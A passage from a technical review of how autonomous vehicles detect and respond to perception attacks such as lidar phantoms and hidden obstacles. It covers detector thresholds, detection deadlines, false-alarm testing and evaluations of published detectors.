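Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the two thresholds with a response that grows with risk. Their system, RAIL, combines three cues: a mismatch between planned and actual steering (r₁), a short time to collision (r₂) and lidar readings unlike those in normal driving (r₃). Each cue lies between 0 and 1:

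risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃)

When the risk exceeds 0.3, RAIL mixes the normal driving command with a safer one, such as a speed cap or extra braking, and gives the safer command more weight as the risk rises. A learning algorithm chooses among the safer commands and is rewarded when no human has to take over soon afterwards.

In the MetaDrive simulator, the attacker placed a phantom 4 m ahead in the lidar data for 5 seconds out of every 30. With RAIL, 11% of attacked runs ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 20% for the best of three other driving systems. Humans took over in 3% of runs instead of 17%. RAIL also has to avoid intervening too much. Without the penalty for strong interventions, its average speed in the simulator fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and it completed fewer trips.

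The study counted needless braking as a successful attack only if the car crashed or left the road, so its results give little evidence about milder harm from phantoms. It also did not test hiding attacks, which the risk formula may handle badly. If an attack removes a real obstacle from perception, the time-to-collision cue can fall to zero. Even at its maximum, the lidar cue alone raises the risk only to 0.3, and RAIL acts only above 0.3. Removing the time-to-collision cue in normal driving cut the success rate from 0.85 to 0.67, a larger drop than from removing either of the other two cues.

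### When the detector cannot tell which attack it faces

A disagreement between sensors often fits two different attacks. If the camera reports a car at 50 m and the lidar doesn't, an attacker may have made the camera detect a phantom car or hidden a real one from the lidar. The survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) argues that a yes-or-no alarm is not enough for recovery, which also requires knowing which components are corrupted and since when. With only a second or so available, the vehicle may have to act without that diagnosis.

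Gentle slowing is then a reasonable compromise as long as the vehicle can still recover from either mistake. With the obstacle at 50 m and a car 20 m behind, the vehicle can slow at 2 m/s² for 1.34 seconds and still be able to stop in time. If the object is a phantom, the slowdown would have to last 6.7 seconds to use up the gap behind. The shorter limit gives the vehicle 26 frames to check whether the object is real, for instance by testing whether it blocks the view of what is behind it.

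If the evidence is still ambiguous at the deadline, the vehicle has to either brake or keep going. Let H be the harm of hitting a real obstacle and F the expected harm of braking hard for a phantom in the current traffic. Braking is the better choice when the probability that the obstacle is real exceeds F/(F + H). For example, if H is 20 times F, the vehicle should brake at any probability above about 5%. If a lorry is so close behind that H is only twice F, the threshold rises to about 33%. These numbers are illustrative. The probability has to be estimated separately, because the CUSUM statistic measures evidence of an attack rather than evidence that the object exists.

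Handing over to a human takes too long in this example. An attentive driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² can avoid only obstacles at least 83 m away, or 63 m away if the vehicle slows at 2 m/s² during those 2.5 seconds.

A minimal-risk manoeuvre can itself be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre planned without analysing the surroundings should not be called minimal-risk, since stopping may leave an unacceptable risk. An attack on perception makes that analysis harder, so the vehicle needs at least one trustworthy view of the lane beside it before it pulls over.

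Regulators are starting to set limits on such manoeuvres. A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle regulation website, lists final amendments that cover fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" and deceleration limits. Countries have six months to object to the related draft regulation, according to a United Nations notice (2026), so it was not yet in force in early October 2026.

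### An attacker who keeps triggering the first step

A low threshold makes it easy for an attacker to disturb traffic. Suppose each brief phantom makes the vehicle slow at 2 m/s² for 1.34 seconds, then speed up again at 1 m/s². One phantom every four seconds has little effect, because the vehicle regains its speed each time. If a phantom appears every two seconds, the vehicle loses 2.7 m/s and regains only 0.7 m/s in each cycle, which would bring it from 20 m/s to a standstill in about 20 seconds.

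A minimum speed for precautionary slowing prevents this. At 15 m/s, an obstacle at 50 m already leaves 41 frames before hard braking, so slowing further brings less benefit. The designer could also make the vehicle ignore the lower threshold for a while after several false triggers, but an attacker could then use phantoms to disable the early response before a hiding attack. It is safer to limit the strength of repeated responses while the detector keeps gathering evidence at full sensitivity.

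Guarantees about recovery can also depend on how often attacks come. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), whose examples involve temperature control, guarantees safety under repeated attacks only if each part recovers quickly and a minimum time passes between attack cycles, an interval that the attacker controls on the road.

A first step that looks harmless can cause trouble when many vehicles take it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes requested a confirmation check first. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delayed responses added to congestion. A commentary from Stanford CIS describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.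 The fleet was not under attack, but a series of phantoms along a busy road could cause similar queues if every suspicious object required a remote check.

### Keeping enough time to recover

So far, the designer has chosen the thresholds first and then worked out whether the response would be in time. Xu, Chen and colleagues, in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from the response instead. Their detector uses the highest alarm threshold that still leaves the system able to recover. At each control step it does the following:

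1. Predict the sensor readings from the previous readings and the last command, and add up the prediction errors over a recent window.
2. Calculate the range of states the system could really be in, given that some readings may be false.
3. Check, for each of the next three steps, whether some sequence of commands could bring the system from every state in that range to a target region in time, without entering an unsafe state.
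4. Lower the threshold if any of the three checks fails, and raise it if there is time to spare.
5. If the error sum exceeds the threshold, switch to a recovery controller.

The second step links the detector's sensitivity to safety. As long as there has been no alarm, the prediction errors have stayed below the threshold, which limits how far an attack can have pushed the system. A higher threshold allows more undetected error and a wider range of possible states. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s, with a camera running at 20 frames a second, each metre of uncertainty about the distance leaves one less frame in which to respond.

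The range would grow without limit if the detector only carried it forward, so a slower program periodically reviews the recorded commands and readings. It looks for the smallest number of attacked sensors that could explain them, then calculates how far the true state could be from its estimate. The fast calculation then restarts from this narrower range.

To keep the third step fast, the detector shrinks the target region by the uncertainty and checks whether the commands can reach what remains. It reuses most of this work when it checks the following step. In the largest simulation, the check took 4.3 milliseconds of a 40-millisecond control step.

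Xu and colleagues compared their detector with a fixed-window detector and a CUSUM detector on three simulated systems, with 100 runs for each of three attacks. A run counted as a miss if, just before the alarm, the system could no longer guarantee recovery throughout the next three steps. Their detector had no misses. Each range below spans the results for the three attacks.

| Simulated system | False positives, recovery-guaranteed | False positives, fixed window | False positives, CUSUM | Misses per 100 runs, fixed window | Misses per 100 runs, CUSUM |
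|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 1.2–1.3% | 4.8–7.2% | 2.6–4.4% | 59–82 | 37–77 |
| Lane keeping | 6.8–8.3% | 12.6–17.2% | 8.6–16.1% | 72–80 | 54–63 |
| Aircraft pitch | 3.3–6.1% | 3.6–5.1% | 4.1–5.5% | 69–95 | 66–73 |

The detector adjusts its threshold to avoid misses, so its count of zero is not very surprising. A miss also does not necessarily lead to a crash, because a system with only two recoverable steps left may still recover. For aircraft pitch, under two of the three attacks, the new detector raised more false alarms than both of the detectors it was compared with.

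The false positive rates are far too high for a road vehicle if every alarm triggers a full recovery. If they are shares of control steps, even 1.2% means about 1,080 false alarms an hour. They also depend heavily on conditions. In the platoon simulation, the rate rose from zero to 53.1% when the researchers quadrupled the noise and halved the target region. (For one setting, the paper gives 1.31% in its main results and 0.63% in this comparison.)

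The researchers also drove a small four-wheeled car around a circular track at 0.3 m/s and falsified its direction sensor. With their detector, the car returned to the middle of the track. With a fixed-window detector, the car was still on the track when the alarm came, but left it during the recovery attempt and hit an obstacle. The paper describes one such comparison, which demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its reliability.

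Precautionary slowing could reduce the false alarms in such a design. With the obstacle at 50 m, slowing at 2 m/s² postpones the last moment at which the car can still avoid a collision from frame 16 to frame 26, so the detector could keep a high threshold for longer. However, the guarantee assumes a linear model of the system, bounded noise and a known set of unsafe states. A car hidden from perception would be missing from that set, and the adaptive detectors have the same weakness.

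## Testing a detector against its deadline

Published tests of attack detectors usually report the share of frames that the detector classified correctly. To judge whether a vehicle is safe, an assessor needs a different figure: the share of attacks for which the alarm comes too late, at a false alarm rate that is acceptable on the road. An assessor can measure it as follows:

1. Set the threshold to meet the limit on false alarms per hour, then confirm the rate on separate recordings of attack-free driving.
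2. Keep the threshold fixed and run many attacks that start at different moments and last for different numbers of frames.
3. For every attack, record the time from onset to alarm, or record that no alarm came.
4. Calculate the detection deadline for each run and report the share of attacks whose alarm misses it.
5. Let the detector's alarms control the vehicle, in simulation or on a test track, and check whether it avoids the collision.

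The false alarm limit comes first because a lower threshold shortens every delay. A team that starts with the attacks can reach almost any delay it likes by accepting more false alarms. (If the threshold changes with the deadline, as in adaptive detectors, the team has to fix the rule for changing it.)

### Why accuracy and the ROC curve are not enough

Per-frame accuracy depends heavily on how many of the test frames are attacked. If an hour of driving contains one eight-frame attack, a detector that never raises an alarm still classifies 99.99% of the frames correctly.

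The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) avoids that problem. It plots the share of attacked frames that the detector flags against the share of clean frames that it flags, with one point for each threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But most of this area comes from thresholds that no vehicle could use. A limit of one false alarm an hour, or one clean frame in 72,000, lies at the left edge of the curve.

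Two detectors with the same area under the ROC curve can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. Suppose that for detector A, 16% of attacked frames have the same distribution of scores as clean frames, and the rest score higher than any clean frame. For detector B, 16% of clean frames have the same distribution of scores as attacked frames, and the rest score lower than any attacked frame. Both have an area of 0.92, but at one false alarm an hour, A flags 84% of attacked frames and B flags about one in 11,500.

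Shuffling the frames also leaves the area unchanged, so the area contains no information about delay. Suppose a detector flags 24 of the 32 frames in an attack, a detection rate of 75% per frame. If it misses every fourth frame, it can raise an alarm at once, but if it misses the first eight, it would probably not catch an eight-frame attack at all.

Average errors have a similar weakness. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored defences partly by the average error in the estimated distance to the car ahead. Under one attack, randomly altering the images cut the average error within 20 m from 18.3 to 4.6 m. But at 60 to 80 m, it changed the average from 4.7 to −22 m, which presumably means distant cars seemed much closer than they were. These averages don't show how many frames in a row were wrong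 or whether the vehicle would have braked in time. Errors in opposite directions also cancel, so an average near zero can hide large mistakes.

### How much driving a false alarm claim needs

A detector may raise no false alarms in a test because the test was short. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^−λT. This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so after T hours without a false alarm, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/T an hour.

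Akowuah and Kong tested their detector on about 2.5 hours of recordings. If a detector raised no false alarms in that time, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.2 an hour. To show that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, an assessor needs about 3,000 hours, or 216 million frames, without a false alarm.

Even a good detector may raise a false alarm in 3,000 hours of driving. The assessor can allow a few false alarms by testing for longer, provided they fix the number in advance. The next table shows how many hours of driving are needed to support a claim that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, and how often two detectors that meet this limit would pass.

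| False alarms allowed | Hours needed | Chance of passing at one per 2,000 hours | Chance of passing at one per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |

A detector that is only twice as good as the claim will usually fail the shorter tests, so a designer who wants to pass should aim for a rate several times lower than the limit. Aiming for the lower rate adds little delay.

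A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would record 3,000 hours in four days. The detector can log its alarms without controlling the cars. If the designers change the detector, they can replay the recordings instead of driving again. But if they adjust the threshold until the alarms on those recordings disappear, they need new recordings to confirm the rate.

The total can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. If it rains during 5% of the 3,000 hours, the assessor has only 150 hours of rain. If no false alarms occur in those hours, the data support a false-alarm rate in rain of less than one per 50 hours.

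Correlated errors raise the false alarm rate and also make false alarms harder to count. Two seconds of glare might set off a dozen alarms, but the driver experiences one disturbance. The assessor should decide before the test how to group alarms, for instance by counting those less than ten seconds apart as one.

Errors can also recur at the same place. If a detector fails at one tunnel exit, it may fail on every trip through that tunnel and never on any other route. So 3,000 hours on one commuter route are much weaker evidence than 3,000 hours spread across a country. A cautious assessor can treat each drive as a single observation. If 300 drives on different roads and days contain no false alarm, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of such drives have one. This holds however the errors cluster within a drive, as long as the drives are independent.

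### Varying the attacks

The assessor should vary the distance to the hazard and the state of the detector at the onset of the attack. Some attacks should begin just after a CUSUM has reset, which is the worst case for delay. Attack durations should range from one frame up to the deadline, since two or three frames were enough for some published attacks. Some attacks should also have gaps, which can defeat a k-of-n rule.

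Short attacks are easy to leave out of a test. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes a detector that counts an attack as valid only if it lasts longer than the tracker keeps a lost object in memory. That rule would have excluded the hijacking in the study by Jia and colleagues, where three attacked frames were enough to hijack a tracker that kept lost objects in memory for 60 frames.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) studies vehicles that share perception data. It compares attacks lasting 5, 7, 10 and 20 frames, with fixed thresholds and with screening settings calibrated on clean scenarios. It also keeps every attempted attack in the results, including those that did not change the perception output. However, the listed end frames imply that every attack began at the eleventh frame, so the test varied the duration but not the onset. The results are also given for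 the end of each attack, so they don't show how soon the defence responded.

A claim about late alarms has to be tested on enough attacks, just as a claim about false alarms has to be tested over enough hours. If none of 59 independent attacks leads to a late or missing alarm, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of attacks would lead to one. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 attacks, again with no late or missing alarms. The assessor needs that many attacks for each combination of distance and duration that the claim covers, so most of them will have to be simulated.

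An average detection delay is misleading if it leaves out undetected attacks. Suppose one detector catches 60 of 100 attacks after 4 frames each and misses the other 40, so its average delay over detected attacks is 4 frames. A more sensitive detector catches the same 60 after 4 frames and the other 40 after 30 frames. Its average is 14.4 frames, so it looks slower although it does at least as well on every attack. The assessor can avoid this by reporting the share of all attacks detected by each frame after onset, which shows the result for any deadline. Here, both detectors catch 60% of the attacks within 18 frames, and the more sensitive one catches all of them within 38.

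The test also needs a rule for alarms that come after the attack has stopped. Suppose an attack lasts 8 frames and the deadline is at frame 18. An alarm at frame 11 should count as a success, because the vehicle can still respond. An alarm at frame 25 is too late and counts as a miss, but not as a false alarm, because a real attack caused it. The assessor should choose in advance how long after an attack an alarm can still be attributed to it. Two or three seconds would be reasonable, since a false track can persist for two seconds.

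An alarm that comes before the attack begins is false, and the run cannot be used to measure delay. The assessor should count the false alarm and repeat the run.

### From an alarm to an avoided collision

In a *closed-loop* test, the vehicle acts on the detector's output, and its next camera images depend on what it did. Recorded video cannot show this because the vehicle's motion is fixed, whatever the detector reports. For example, if the detector makes the vehicle slow down early, the deadline moves later and the detector gains frames that the recording doesn't contain.

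The assessor should run each closed-loop scenario in four versions. The first has an attack but no detector, and shows whether the attack is dangerous. The second adds the detector and shows how much it helps. The third keeps the detector but removes the attack, and shows how much harm false alarms do. In the fourth, the assessor artificially triggers the alarm at the first attacked frame. If the vehicle still crashes, as it would when driving at 20 m/s toward a stationary car 40 m ahead, a faster detector would not prevent the crash.

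The assessor should record the impact speed as well as the number of collisions. A phantom attack test should include a car behind the vehicle, because without one even an unnecessary emergency stop looks harmless.

Small robots allow cheap physical tests. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) describes an emergency braking system for a robot in Duckietown, a miniature town for robotics research. It treats safe braking as a function of the robot's speed, its distance from a roadblock and the detector's threshold. These are the right variables, although a small robot needs much less distance to brake than a car.

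Closed-loop results vary a lot between runs. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measured how three camera attacks affected two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. One system, Interfuser, scored 74 without an attack because it drove slowly and ran out of time. Under electromagnetic interference, it scored 100 in three of nine settings and 13 in another. Interference is unlikely to improve driving, so chance events in traffic probably explain much of the difference. An assessor should repeat each scenario many times and keep the traffic the same with and without the detector.

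### What published detectors report

Few published tests of driving-perception detectors report detection delay in frames, which an assessor needs. The AD² detector compares images from three cameras at two successive moments and classifies the newer set as clean or as affected by one of the three attacks. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes an older lidar detector that uses ten past scans to predict where objects should be, then flags clusters of points in the new scan that match nothing in the prediction. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a detector that looks for camera images unlike those in a braking system's training data, and it does report delay in frames.

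| Study | Frames used | Frames a second | False positives | False alarms an hour | Delay reported | Closed-loop test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | 2 | 20 | 0 of 1,780 pairs | below about 120 | no | attacks only |
| Cho and colleagues, many fake points | 10 past, 1 new | 10 | 4.5% of scans | 1,620 | no | no |
| Cho and colleagues, few fake points | 10 past, 1 new | 10 | 9.3% of scans | about 3,350 | no | no |
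| Cai and Koutsoukos | 1 with CUSUM, or 5 to 20 | 20 | 0 to 2 of 108 runs | below about 14 to 30 | 12 to 21 frames on average | stopped at the alarm |

(The hourly figures for AD² and for Cai and Koutsoukos are upper limits at 95% confidence. Those for ADoPT simply multiply the error rate by 36,000 scans an hour, so several errors in a row count separately.)

AD² made no mistakes on its test set, but the set is only large enough to support a false positive rate below about 0.17%. The real limit is probably higher, because all the test images came from one simulated route and neighbouring pairs were only a second apart. The training data also contained the same three types of attack, so the perfect score shows little about unfamiliar ones. Sahu and colleagues tested the attacks in closed loop but the detector only on recorded images, so the results don't show whether its alarms would have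 prevented the crashes.

AD² labels a pair of frames as clean when an attacked frame is followed by a clean one, so an alarm on that pair would be a false positive. This makes sense for finding corrupted images, but a vehicle could still benefit from an alarm one frame after the attack.

An attack can do harm without disturbing every frame, which matters when choosing attack patterns. In some tests, Sahu and colleagues disturbed only every eleventh frame, or roughly two frames a second, and the blur attack still cut the score of the other driving system, Transfuser, from 100 to 36. A detector that examines each pair of frames could in principle flag every disturbed frame.

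ADoPT caught 95 to 98% of fake objects made of many points and 85% of those made of few. Cho and colleagues chose the settings that came closest to the ideal corner of the ROC plot, where the detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms. This gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a percentage point of missed attacks. At ten scans a second, one percentage point of false positives means 360 false alarms an hour.

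Requiring several suspicious scans before raising an alarm might reduce the false alarms, but the published test doesn't show whether it would, because each fake object appeared in only one scan, after a clean history. In a longer attack, a fake object that the detector misses once becomes part of the history, and the next scan may match that history. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting detected fake points before they enter the history, but they did not test this against attacks lasting several scans.

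ADoPT's computing time is also a problem. The original version took 2.1 seconds, and a faster version that kept about 87% of the original accuracy took 0.7 seconds. If a vehicle brakes for a phantom with another car 20 m behind, the detector has 1.8 seconds after braking begins. The original version would miss that deadline unless the vehicle took at least 0.3 seconds to start braking. Newer computers may run the detector faster than the 2023 test machine did.

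Results can change considerably in a second test, as they did for an earlier lidar detector. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports that the detector caught over 98% of fake vehicles, again inserted into single frames. When Cho and colleagues tested the detector, it wrongly flagged 16% to 21% of clean scans, or about 5,900 to 7,500 an hour.

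Cai and Koutsoukos simulated a car approaching a stopped vehicle from about 100 m at 90 to 100 km/h. They gradually increased the rain in the images beyond the level in the training data. In one run, the braking system's distance estimate was off by almost 11 m and the car crashed. One version of their detector compares each image with several reconstructions made by a neural network and feeds the result into a CUSUM. The other measures how far each image is from typical ones and combines the measurements from 5 to 20 successive frames.

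Both versions detected all 92 runs with heavy rain. Average delays ranged from 12 to 21 frames, depending on the settings, which Cai and Koutsoukos chose to keep the average below 25. The paper's text gives the delay as less than 20 frames, but the average for one setting was 20.85. They measured the delay from the moment the rain exceeded the training level. The rain increased gradually, so the first images after that moment looked almost normal. An attack that starts abruptly might be easier to detect.

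The clean runs provide little evidence about false alarms, because 108 runs as long as the 7-second example would total only about 13 minutes. The average delays of 12 to 21 frames also don't show how often an alarm would come too late for the car to stop. In the example run, the car started 97.6 m from the stopped vehicle at 26.9 m/s. If a hiding attack began at that moment, the detector would have 19 frames to raise an alarm, after allowing for the usual latency and braking at 6 m/s². Depending on the full distribution of delays, the share of late alarms could be small or more than half. Cai and Koutsoukos ended each simulation at the alarm, so they did not test whether the car could still stop.

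Counting delay in frames can also hide slow computation. With 20 reconstructions, the CUSUM version needed 75 milliseconds per image, but a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds. On that computer it would have had to skip frames or fall further behind. The paper nevertheless describes its execution times as much smaller than the frame interval. The other version needed about 2 milliseconds.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested an actual attack, in which lines painted on the road steer the car off course. The detector flagged the attack in all 105 runs, 69 of which ended in a crash when the detector wasn't used. They don't report the detection delay for this test, so it's unclear whether the alarms came before the crash became unavoidable.

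PercepGuard, a 2023 detector by Man and colleagues, checks whether objects move as their labels suggest. A neural network predicts an object's class from the sequence of boxes around it, and a mismatch with the perception system's label suggests an attack (*Fight Fire with Fire*, 2023). *FlyTrap* (2025) gives the published true positive rate as 99% and the false positive rate as 5%. The 5% applies to sequences of many frames, so the number of false alarms per hour depends on how often the detector judges a new sequence. At one sequence a second, it would raise 180 false alarms an hour.

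PercepGuard did less well in tests by other researchers. *Fight Fire with Fire* constructed 147 attacked sequences in which perception mistook cars for pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.781. *FlyTrap* adapted PercepGuard to camera drones that follow a person, and the adapted version detected an average of only 2.8% of one type of attack. That is below the published false alarm rate, so an alarm was essentially useless as evidence of that attack. PercepGuard was designed for a different task, so the drone result may not apply to cars.

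AION detects delayed sensor data by checking whether camera images and lidar scans still match over time, even if the attacker has falsified their timestamps. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) reports, as AION's headline result, areas under the ROC curve between 0.92 and 0.98, with low false positives. A lidar delay of one frame reduced the precision of car detection by up to 88.5%, so the harm can begin with the first attacked frame. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of AION as a plug-in defence.

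To estimate the delays those areas imply, we have to assume that scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. An area of 0.92 then corresponds to a shift of 2.0 standard deviations, and an area of 0.98 to a shift of 2.9. At one false alarm per 72,000 frames, the delay law gives delays of about 6 and 3 frames, respectively. The real delays are probably longer, because successive comparisons are likely to share sensor data and extreme scores may not follow a bell curve.

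### ATLAS and its 32-frame attacks

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark with longer attacks than the single-frame tests of the older lidar detectors. It adds simulated attacks to 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. Some attacks insert a phantom vehicle, and others remove the points that belong to a real one. Each drive alternates between blocks of 32 clean scans and 32 attacked scans, and each block lasts 3.2 seconds at ten scans a second.

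Zhang and colleagues chose this length because existing equipment can sustain an attack for several seconds and because some lidar perception systems use up to 32 scans. The length suits their purpose of measuring how often attacks deceive perception. They did not test attack detectors or measure detection delay.

An attack detector could do well on these blocks and still be too slow for a vehicle. A detector that always needed 20 scans would catch every block but miss the nine-scan deadline for a stationary car hidden 60 m ahead. It might also miss a three-frame hijacking altogether. The attacks also always begin after about 3.2, 9.6 and 16 seconds, so a detector trained on these drives might learn the timing instead of the signs of an attack.

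The benchmark contains some evidence about shorter attacks. Zhang and colleagues measured the attack success rate scan by scan for perception systems that combine several scans. For one system that uses four, removing points from a 40-degree sector hid the target about 47% of the time when only one of the four scans had been attacked, and about 90% of the time once all four had been. The rate fell to about 15% at the first clean scan afterwards.

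That might not endanger a vehicle, because a tracker normally bridges a single missed detection. The success rates over whole blocks don't settle this either. In the system with four scans, the memory contains only attacked data for 29 of the 32 attacked scans, so the first three barely affect the result. A success rate of 50% could also mean 16 failures in a row or a failure at every other scan, and a tracker would handle these very differently.

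The removal results also leave out some gaps. The simulated laser sometimes fails to fire, as real equipment does, and Zhang and colleagues exclude those scans from the success rate. This is reasonable for measuring how perception responds to a successful removal, but the rate overstates how continuously the attack hides a car.

An assessor could adapt ATLAS to test attack detectors, because Zhang and colleagues released the code that generates the attacks. The attacks should start at random moments and last 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 16 scans as well as 32. The assessor would also need to run a tracker and the vehicle's controls to find out which attacks cause harm.

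Long blocks also make it easier to detect attacks by chance. At ADoPT's false positive rate of 4.5% per scan, and assuming independent errors, a detector that ignored the attack would still raise an alarm in 77% of the 32-scan blocks, compared with 13% of three-scan attacks. The assessor should therefore measure how often the detector raises an alarm in clean stretches of the same length, and report that rate alongside the detection rate.

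The clean versions of all 195 drives total only about 65 minutes, so even a test with no false alarms would show only that the detector's false alarm rate is below about 2.8 an hour.
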